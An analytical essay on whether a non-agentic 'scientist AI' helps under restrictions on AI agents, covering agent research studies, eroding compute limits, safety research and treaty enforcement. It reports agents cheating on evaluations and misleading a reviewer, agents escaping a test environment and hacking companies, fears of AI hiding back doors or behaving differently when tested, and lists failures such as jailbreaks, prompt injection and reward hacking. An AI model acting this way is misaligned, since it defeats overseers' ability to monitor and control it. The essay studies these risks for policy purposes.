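Research that requires days of practical work is a harder case for a system that only answers questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and separate credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out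 of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, which a question-answering system could not have done, but their judgement was poor. They tested good hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for using the model. No automated review recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

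The scientist AI cycle is meant to prevent some of these failures. Like the blood-marker test above, an experiment on a dataset too small to separate two hypotheses would score low on expected information gain. A predictor that calculated this well could give human researchers a way to spot uninformative experiments, which the agents lacked. People would still have to do the engineering, which agents already do well.

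The evidence is thin, however. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written the submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, failed in similar ways on one of the tests, so the failures are less likely to be due to a quirk of one model or its software. The researchers plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

### How much performance a ban on agents gives up

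Gwern would expect agents to overtake tools in science, as in other fields. Besides the argument about the speed of human review, he argues that systems learn more when they can act, because a fixed dataset limits how far they can improve. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional level at Go by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

Choosing data well can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, each result rules out half the possibilities, and they need about ten tests. Testing doses at random would typically take hundreds. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern, in which choosing examples well reduces the number needed to reach a small error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of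 log(1/ε).

But scientist AI would share this advantage. By calculating expected information gain, it would recommend testing the middle dose, since the two possible results are about equally likely and each test yields close to one bit. The efficiency comes from choosing the right test, whether a person or a machine carries it out. An agent keeps its advantage where it can run huge numbers of trials by itself, as AlphaGo did, because people cannot take part in every round.

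In most laboratory science, experiments take much longer than the human decisions between them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Google DeepMind also expects laboratory work to limit the speed of much of science, since even a robot cannot make cells grow faster. If an experiment takes three weeks and a scientist takes a day to decide on the next one, removing the scientist speeds up the cycle by less than 5 per cent. In Gwern's example of a trading system, by contrast, human review took half the time. The case for agents is therefore much stronger in trading or programming than in drug development.

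Even if agents were better at everything, a hospital could not use one during a ban, so it would still benefit from a predictor. The performance that society gives up is a drawback of the restriction, and the formula counts it in D. This loss also gives people a reason to break the rules, but it does not reduce the predictor's value to those who follow them.

If anything, Gwern's argument implies that the predictor would be more valuable under a ban, because agents and predictors are partly substitutes. Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme finds four useful drugs in a decade with neither agents nor a predictor, seven with only a predictor, ten with only agents, and eleven with both. The predictor adds one drug when agents are available and three when they are not. The better agents are at the predictor's job, the less a predictor adds when they are available, and the more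 a ban increases its value. This contradicts the dilemma's assumption that an effective restriction makes the predictor less valuable.

### The comparison with tools that stay lawful

The example depends on how many drugs the programme would find without agents or scientist AI, and a critic has a better argument here. Most restrictions on agents would leave AlphaFold and other specialized tools in use, and many would leave chat models too. If those tools raised the number from four to seven and scientist AI could not raise it further, the dilemma would hold for this benefit, but only because good substitutes already existed.

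Bengio and colleagues write that narrow AI systems might be sufficient "(for now)" because most research concerns a particular field. For problems that call for a more creative, general approach, they add, developers could use a powerful scientist AI to train specialized systems that know only about the relevant field. The general system would still have to be better at something than the tools researchers already have, and the plausible candidates are calibration, honesty and generality.

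A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the claims it gives a 70 per cent probability are true. Scientists need calibration when they can test only a few ideas out of many. AlphaFold offers something close to it in a narrow field, since it reports its confidence in each part of a predicted structure. Google DeepMind describes calibration in open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI's model attempted ten research-level mathematics problems in a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, but that experts found an error in one that OpenAI had been confident about.

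Calibration alone is not enough. If one in ten drug candidates works, a system that gives every candidate a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Scientist AI would also have to give higher probabilities to the candidates that work, and do so more reliably than a chat model does.

An honest system would report what it estimates to be true, even if users would prefer to hear something else. Bengio and colleagues argue that current chat models tend to flatter users because developers tune them to human preferences, whereas scientist AI would never be rewarded for pleasing anyone. The value of this honesty depends on how easily people can check an answer. A mathematician can check a Lean proof without trusting the model that wrote it, and a bad drug suggestion will usually fail in the laboratory. Honesty matters more when the truth emerges only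 years later, as with a drug's long-term side effects, or when people cannot safely run the test, as in some AI safety research.

LawZero's mathematical result of July 2026 only partly supports the claim about honesty, because it covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are likely to be the more common problem in drug research, and better protection from hidden goals would not make the predictions more accurate.

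Scientist AI's advantage over specialized tools would be its generality. AlphaFold cannot determine whether a protein is a good target for treating liver disease, or whether a proposed experiment would settle the question. Chat models are already general, so to improve on them scientist AI would also need to be well calibrated. Existing tools lack that combination, but achieving it would probably require a very large model. Caps on computation might prevent anyone from building one, and even without caps Bengio expects the cost to reach billions of dollars.

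The wording of the restriction could also change how scientist AI compares with chat models. If the law limits unattended action, both stay lawful and compete directly. A stricter law might forbid any model that users can easily turn into an agent. That would remove many chat models and make scientist AI a more valuable addition, but only if users couldn't easily turn scientist AI into an agent too.

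Bengio and colleagues support the three advantages with arguments and a research plan, but do not report a comparison with chat models or specialized tools. The decisive comparison can't be made until someone trains a scientist AI with about as much data and computation as its rivals. Researchers could then adapt Kirgis and colleagues' method by taking questions from finished but unpublished studies. They would ask each system for the probability of every possible result and which experiment to run next, then compare the answers with what the original scientists found.

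Such a test would measure calibration and usefulness on questions whose answers no system could have seen. It would also show how much of b₁ comes from scientist AI itself. If a chat model did equally well, scientist AI would add little to ordinary research under a restriction, and b₁ would have to come from uses where people cannot check the answers themselves.

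## Safety research during a restriction and how the restriction ends

If governments mean to lift a restriction one day, or if it will weaken whatever they intend, its value depends partly on what people learn in the meantime about how to build powerful AI safely. The dilemma implies that nobody needs this research while a restriction works, which would be true only if the restriction lasted forever. The answers are hard to check, because the decisive test would be to run a superintelligent agent and see whether humans kept control of it.

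Suppose that a restriction will last ten years and that researchers would need twelve to learn how to build a safe superintelligent agent. If scientist AI made them a third faster, they would finish in nine years, before the restriction ended. If the restriction could last thirty years, they would finish in time anyway, and scientist AI would only bring the answer forward by three years. Scientist AI and a restriction therefore make each other more valuable when the restriction will end before researchers could finish without scientist AI.

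### Why a fixed limit weakens

Limits on training computation lose force over time, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and a given capability takes fewer operations each year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a project that needs 27 units of computation today will need 9 next year, 3 the year after and 1 in three years. More generally, if a project needs k times as much computation as the limit allows, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the limit stops blocking the project after t years:

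t = log k / log r

Estimates of r differ widely. One method, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to find the first model that reached a given capability level and then look for later models that reached it with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. With a limit of 1 unit, the 27-unit project would become possible after nearly five years at the twofold rate, less than two years at the sixfold rate, and about ten months at the sixtyfold rate.

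Cheaper hardware makes evasion even easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines a threefold yearly gain from algorithms with a 1.3-fold yearly gain in the computation a dollar buys, which together would cut an evader's costs by almost three quarters each year.

Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would soon have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. For example, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at full capacity, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training became three times as efficient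 each year, then three years later the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 27 days.

For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold on its own. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

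It is less clear how fast algorithms would improve during a restriction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. If later advances are similar, they will help a small hidden project less than the headline rates suggest. But according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), even a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in its catalogue.

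These findings are compatible, because researchers can use a few chips to discover a method that is useful only on many. In that case, small evaders are less of a threat than the trend implies. The greater danger is a government that keeps large data centres, leaves the agreement, and uses everything researchers have discovered in the meantime.

### What researchers would ask a trusted predictor

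Bengio and colleagues propose using scientist AI to help study whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent with an assurance of safety. This may be impossible for some fundamental reason, perhaps one that matters only as the agent gains computing power. If a safe design is possible, researchers would ask how to build it and whether the assurance could be a proof or only a probability. They would also look for experiments to decide between competing hypotheses about safety. If doubts remained, they would ask whether they could continue the research while being confident at every step that it would not cause a catastrophe.

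How a restriction should end depends partly on whether a safe design for autonomous agents is possible. If it isn't, governments have a reason to make the restriction permanent and to invest in enforcing it. If it is, they can keep the restriction until the design is ready. Bengio and colleagues suspect that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue one, which could emerge despite any treaty.

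An agent with its own goals has a stake in these answers, so Bengio fears it could hide back doors in its designs. He told Wiblin that using an untrusted AI system to design the next generation is the "most crazy, dangerous bet" now under way. Good behaviour in tests would not reassure him, since the system may know it is being tested. Wiblin expected companies to automate AI research anyway and to justify it by saying the AI had monitored itself and found nothing wrong.

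Since hidden goals are what Bengio fears in an agent, LawZero's mathematical result is more relevant here than in drug research.

### What agents already contribute to safety research

But agents are already doing useful safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.

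| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it represents internally as false |
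| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents saw their scores but never the test questions. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model.

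A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero overall. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

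For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The recruits spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

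The agents also did about as well in thirty runs where they chose their own direction as in thirty where they started from a human idea, which is harder to explain away. They therefore did not seem to need human guidance on this kind of problem.

In a further experiment, which came closer to what Bengio warns against, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so it could not have detected an unfamiliar one.

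Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they limit their claims to failures that people can already measure. Agents built on the same model did badly on the open-ended research questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

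### What a restriction would cost safety research

A restriction that covered such agents would slow this work. The computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty would not slow it by themselves, because half an hour on one chip is thousands of times less computation than the level at which monitoring of training begins. But governments would have another reason to restrict these agents, since an agent that can search for training methods that make models more honest can probably also search for methods that make them more capable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) predicts that automated search will be especially good at finding improvements that need little computing power, the kind that a computing limit cannot stop. The agents most useful for safety research could therefore also do the most to weaken the restriction.

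Scientist AI would have to make up for the loss of autonomous agents, but it could do only part of their work. People would need to write and run the code, which would slow down experiments that now take half an hour. But Scientist AI's predictions could reduce the number of experiments needed. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to estimate whether a method will work before anyone tries it, because some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. They also propose forecasting which new failures the next generation of models will have. A non-agentic system could make both kinds of forecast. It would be most useful where experiments are slow or benchmarks do not exist, which is where today's agents have demonstrated the least ability.

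A full ban would also make it illegal to run the agents whose long-term behaviour researchers most need to observe. A predictor could learn from records made before the ban, but its forecasts about stronger agents would be extrapolations.

Scientist AI could erode a restriction too, because a system that can predict which safety methods will work might also predict which algorithms will make training cheaper. Barnett counts any AI that could substantially help people develop a dangerous system as "catastrophically dangerous", whether or not it is an agent. Governments that accepted this definition would have to guard a capable scientist AI and control which questions people could ask it, or ban anyone from building it.

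### Whether anyone could check the advice

Honesty solves only some of the problems of relying on AI for safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes sabotage by a scheming agent from two other ways that such research could fail. The AI and the researchers working with it might find no solution and know that they had failed. Or they might produce a convincing solution with a critical error that nobody notices, and go ahead believing it works. Scientist AI is designed to rule out sabotage, but even a perfectly honest system could make an error that nobody notices.

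Bengio and colleagues plan to let users question any part of an explanation in more depth, as scientists do when they review each other's work. Another AI could ask questions too. But they expect the system's direct answers will often be more precise than its explanations and will generally remain impossible to interpret. People might have to choose between an explanation they can understand and a direct answer that is more likely to be right.

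A good track record on questions that researchers can test would help, but it would be weak evidence that the predictor is right about superintelligent agents. Researchers could find out within hours whether it had correctly predicted a new training method's effect on sycophancy, but nobody has data on superintelligent agents. Even a calibrated answer might not be enough to act on. If the predictor gave a design a 97 per cent chance of being safe, the remaining risk would be three times the 1 per cent that Bengio called unacceptable in his interview with Wiblin.

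A proof of safety would be easier to check, but people would still have to judge whether its assumptions held for a real system, as they must with LawZero's result.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the related worry that the answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might include building an agent. In safety research, people would ask for instructions to build one. They could reduce the danger by using the predictor mainly to find flaws in designs that people propose. Experts can often confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out, but no amount of checking can establish that a design has none. Used this way, the predictor could give governments good reasons to keep a restriction but would rarely give them enough reason to lift one.

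### What a pause is for

Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a safety research field with years of success and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise describes a long moratorium as time to understand AI, solve the safety problems and adapt to a world with advanced AI.

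Scher and colleagues doubt that automated research could make the halt much shorter. They argue that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and might not be trustworthy or controllable. Scientist AI is meant to be trustworthy, but it might still be too weak.

Their draft treaty also leaves little room for anyone to build scientist AI. It exempts AI for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, but scientist AI is general. Like Aguirre's caps, the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations would apply to predictors as well as agents. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. Training runs above a hundredth of the cap could use only methods on an approved list, and scientist AI needs a new method. The treaty's technical body could add that method to the list, but the United States and China could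 each veto the decision.

*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, gives a pause a similar purpose. Its plan begins with measures to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, followed by international institutions strong enough to survive geopolitical rivalry. After that, people would develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and learn to engineer AI that is safe by design and under human control. The outline gives no specific role to non-agentic AI. Scientist AI could count as safe-by-design engineering, but that work comes in the last phase, too late to help if the earlier measures failed. In *Keep the Future Human*, by contrast, people would use Aguirre's Tool AI during the prohibition.

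Others want to slow development or be able to stop it later. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, to give society more time to solve the problems. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for starting now to build the capacity to restrain AI, in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Under either approach, a predictor could be useful early, because governments would repeatedly have to decide how fast to go or whether to stop.

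A halt may also end before anyone has met the conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between keeping the agreement while a secret project may be close to superintelligence and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. A tested scientist AI could help them estimate the risks of each choice. To have one by then, they would have to exempt it from the computing cap years in advance and accept that it might also speed up the cap's erosion.

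## Whether an alternative makes a restriction easier to adopt and keep

The total in the value formula depended mostly on whether scientist AI would change the chance of a working restriction. Bengio and colleagues hope it would raise that chance. But a state that broke the rules could also use scientist AI, and might benefit more from it than a state that followed them.

### What a state gains by breaking the rules

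A self-interested state will comply with a restriction if its gain from breaking the rules is no greater than the harm it avoids by complying plus the penalty it expects. Let A be the value of agents to a state that breaks the rules and L the value of lawful tools to a state that complies. Let H be the harm a state avoids by not running agents of its own. The expected penalty, E, is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that inspectors detect the violation. The state complies if:

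A − L ≤ H + E

Suppose agents are worth 100 to a state that breaks the rules, lawful tools are worth 40 to one that complies, and complying avoids harm worth 10. Breaking the rules gains the state 60, and the harm offsets 10 of that, so the expected penalty must be at least 50. If inspectors detect half of all violations, the penalty itself must be at least 100.

Now suppose scientist AI raises the complier's value from 40 to 60. If agents already do everything scientist AI can do, it is a pure substitute for them. A rule-breaker then gains nothing by adding it, and an expected penalty of 30 is enough. But if scientist AI makes agents more useful, it is a complement. A rule-breaker with both might have 140, and the expected penalty would have to be 70.

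| Scientist AI is | Value to a rule-breaker | Value to a complier | Harm avoided | Expected penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not available | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| a pure substitute | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| a partial substitute | 110 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| equally useful to both | 120 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| a complement | 140 | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Scientist AI therefore makes the restriction easier to keep only if it adds more for compliers than for rule-breakers.

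The size of the required penalty matters because governments struggle to threaten severe penalties convincingly. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. If the same is true of AI, lowering the penalty a treaty needs may be more practical than threatening a larger one.

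Whether scientist AI is a substitute or a complement also affects whether a state signs a restriction at all. Suppose that other states' agents would cause it 45 of harm, on top of the 10 from its own. Without a restriction, the state would have 100 − 10 − 45 = 45. With a restriction that everyone kept, it would have only 40, so it would refuse to sign. If scientist AI is a pure substitute, the state would have 60 with the restriction and still 45 without it, so it signs. If scientist AI is a complement, the state would have 85 without the restriction, so it still refuses.

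### Which uses of scientist AI replace agents

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that governments and funders can reduce risks by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. They would delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and speed up substitute, safety and defensive technologies. Co-author Anders Sandberg explains these terms in a chapter of the same name. A substitute provides the same benefits as a risky technology with less risk. A safety technology modifies the risky technology so that it does less damage. A defensive technology reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology.

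Sandberg cites replacements for ozone-damaging chemicals as one example of a substitute. A refrigerator maker with a good replacement gained little from also keeping the old chemical, so the replacement was close to a pure substitute.

Scientist AI is harder to classify because some of its uses replace agents and others support them. As a research tool, it is a partial substitute for agents, because researchers who already have them gain less from it.

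A guardrail is a complement to agents, since it is useless to anyone who runs none. A bank that would not trust an unguarded agent might run a guarded one, so a good guardrail makes agents more valuable. It also reduces the harm that agents do, so a state avoids less harm by complying with a restriction. Suppose a guardrail raises the value of agents from 100 to 115 and cuts the harm from 10 to 4. If a state that complies still gets only 40, the expected penalty needed to make compliance worthwhile rises from 50 to 71.

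This counts against Bengio and colleagues' hope that scientist AI would help countries agree, because LawZero plans to build the guardrail first. The problem is smaller than the figures suggest, since each violation would do less damage if the guardrail worked. Legislators could also permit agents that run behind an approved guardrail. If those agents were worth 80 to a complier, the required penalty would be only 115 − 80 = 35, even if complying then avoided no harm. Whether the guardrail weakens or strengthens the restriction therefore depends partly on whether compliers may use it with their own agents.

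Bengio's later plan to build an agent from the predictor supports the same conclusion as the guardrail. If he is right that this is possible, a rule-breaker could use the predictor as part of a forbidden agent, which would make the predictor more valuable to rule-breakers than to anyone else.

Nobody has measured how these effects compare. Researchers could start by giving the same predictor to similar laboratories with and without agents and comparing how much their results improve. A larger improvement in the laboratories without agents would indicate that the predictor is a substitute for agents. But states want more from agents than scientific results, so a predictor could substitute for agents in laboratories and complement them in the armed forces.

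### What climate treaties suggest

Economists have studied a similar question, whether a new technology makes countries more willing to join a climate treaty and stay in it. No world government can force a country to stay, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member would do better by leaving.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, uses a simple model in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (2010) to show how hard this is to achieve. Country i cuts its emissions by qᵢ, and all countries together cut theirs by Q. Every country benefits from the total but pays for its own cuts, at a cost that rises steeply:

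payoff = bQ − cqᵢ²/2

In an example with 100 countries, and with b and c both equal to 1, a country acting alone cuts its emissions by 1 unit. Treaty members consider the benefits to one another, so each of k members cuts by k units. In a treaty of four, each member would have a payoff of 104. If one left, the other three would cut less, but the country that left would save enough by reducing its own cuts to raise its payoff to 105.5. The treaty therefore stops at three members. It raises total cuts from 100 to 106 units, while full cooperation would raise them to 10,000.

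Barrett adds a second technology, which removes carbon dioxide directly from the air. Suppose that removing a unit costs 19.5 and gives each country a benefit of 1. Removal is then worthwhile only for a group of at least 20 countries. Each member of a group of 20 has a reason to stay, because the others would stop if it left. In one simulation, a treaty that combined this technology with ordinary emission cuts raised the countries' total payoff to 63,960, compared with 10,538 under a treaty on emission cuts alone. The combined treaty still achieved only 11 per cent of what full cooperation would bring. When Barrett raised the cost of removal to 79.5 and changed nothing else, the combined treaty was no longer self-enforcing.

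The technology helps in this model because members would lose its benefits if they left. Scientist AI doesn't obviously work that way, because a laboratory that uses a predictor to find a drug benefits whether or not its government stays in an agreement to restrict agents.

In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett asked whether a climate treaty would do better if it focused on developing and adopting new technologies. He concluded that it generally would not, according to Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw's *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (2009). The exception was technologies with increasing returns, which become more worthwhile for each country as others adopt them, as telephones did. Scientist AI might have increasing returns if countries pooled their experimental data and each new member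 improved everyone's predictions. Nobody has shown that this effect would be large enough to keep countries in a treaty.

Hoel and de Zeeuw are more optimistic than Barrett because their model allows research to lower the cost of adopting the new technology. Each country that adopts it gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, so a country will adopt without a treaty once its own cost falls to 1. Suppose there are ten countries and lowering the cost to 1 takes 50 units of research. Each country pays 5 for research and 1 for adoption and receives a benefit of 10, for a net gain of 4. No country has a reason to contribute less, because the cost would then stay above 1 and nobody would adopt. If the research took more than 90 units, the costs would exceed the benefits, and the model would give Barrett's pessimistic result again.

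The arrangement can fail even when the research is cheap enough, because no country will contribute if none expects the others to. Governments would still need to agree on funding, but they would not have to police adoption. *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* recommends a similar approach, with collective funding for basic research and common technology standards. The approach is attractive mainly because it gives countries positive reasons to take part and does not depend on enforcing compliance.

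Hoel and de Zeeuw's result suggests that paying to make scientist AI good and cheap could be more effective than asking countries to promise to use it. But switching to clean energy reduces the coal a country burns, while a country can adopt scientist AI and still run agents. The result therefore applies only to the extent that scientist AI replaces agents.

Treaty members could also try to keep some of the benefits for themselves. Hoel and de Zeeuw cite earlier work showing that an environmental treaty can attract more members if it is linked to a research agreement whose benefits go mainly to those who join. Scientist AI could be part of such an agreement if it ran as an online service and members cut off violators. In the complement case above, a violator that was caught would lose 40 of its 140. If inspectors caught half of all violators, the threat of losing access would supply 20 of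 the required 70. This threat would not deter a state that already had its own copy of the system.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether people will support limits on AI without an alternative. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

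Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the change of mood to a series of alarming disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that went unnoticed for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies. These events gave people more reason to fear agents, which raises H in the compliance condition, but did not give them a better alternative. If a government raised its estimate of H from 10 to 30 after such an incident, the required penalty would fall from 50 to 30, the same reduction a pure substitute would bring.

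In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cited the July incident when he called for slower AI progress. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps requires a non-agentic substitute. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer, partly by studying current models.

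The letter and the essay show that people can favour a slowdown without first having a substitute for agents. But under the slowdown Amodei wanted, companies would keep their current agents and improve them more slowly. Those agents would remain lawful to use, so complying would mean giving up much less than it would under a ban.

His later proposals are also modest. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that included limits on how quickly AI could be used to improve itself. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a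 half to five months. He stresses that both estimates are highly uncertain.

A government might accept a delay of a few months without any substitute, but it would give up far more under a ten-year ban. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. If he is right, a substitute would matter most for long restrictions, which the 2026 calls mostly did not request.

Amodei opposes a restriction of that kind, and in the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Scientist AI could weaken the argument about benefits by providing some of them during a pause, but it does much less to address the concern about authoritarian states.

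Demand for agents is another obstacle. Bengio has acknowledged that the world is demanding them, and Axios reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. It also reports that about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. These financial figures cover AI as a whole, so they can't be used to estimate the losses from restricting only agents. But they suggest that companies selling agents, and their shareholders, would resist a restriction. A hospital might be satisfied with a predictor instead, but those companies and shareholders would still lose money.

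Public support for a ban could be easier to win. AI Safety Newsletter reports that over 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, signing a letter takes little effort, and superintelligence is only one kind of system that a restriction on agents might cover. A survey could test the effect of an alternative more directly by asking two similar groups whether they support a ban on autonomous agents, after telling only one group that non-agentic AI would stay available. Greater support in that group would be evidence that scientist AI could help politically, although a government that fears a rival could still reject a ban that voters support.

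### Rivalry between states

US President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the September essay, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei shares some of the concern about rivalry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

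An alternative that replaces agents' civilian benefits does not answer these objections. In the original example, a state gained 60 by breaking the rules. Suppose 20 of that came from medicine, science and business, and 40 from power over rivals. A scientist AI that replaced all the civilian benefits would lower the required penalty from 50 to 30. No purely civilian tool could lower it further, because the remaining gain would come from power over rivals.

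A state may also break the rules because it expects others to. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Suppose a state without agents loses 30 if a rival secretly builds them, but avoids this loss if it has agents too. Once it expects the rival to cheat, the penalty needed to deter it from cheating too rises from 50 to 80, or from 30 to 60 if scientist AI is a pure substitute. An expected penalty of 65 would therefore still deter the state with scientist AI, but not without it. A substitute can help a treaty withstand distrust, but it does not show whether the rival is cheating.

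In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio sketched a treaty that deals with power more directly. Member countries would agree to develop advanced AI only in safe ways, perhaps by using scientist AI, and to share its benefits. They would also promise not to use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily. He would start with a group of democracies, so the treaty would not at first settle the rivalry with China. The promise not to dominate would also need its own enforcement, because a safe AI system could still help one state gain power over another.

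Governments may still cooperate despite Trump's refusal. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates something similar to the industry-wide independent evaluators he proposes. Both measures could make later agreements easier to reach, but neither requires a substitute for agents.

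### Whether the promise of an alternative delays rules

The prospect of scientist AI could also make a restriction less likely. A government under pressure from AI companies might say that a safe alternative is coming and that passing rules now would be premature. If the alternative then arrived late or did not work, the government would have lost time it could have used to act.

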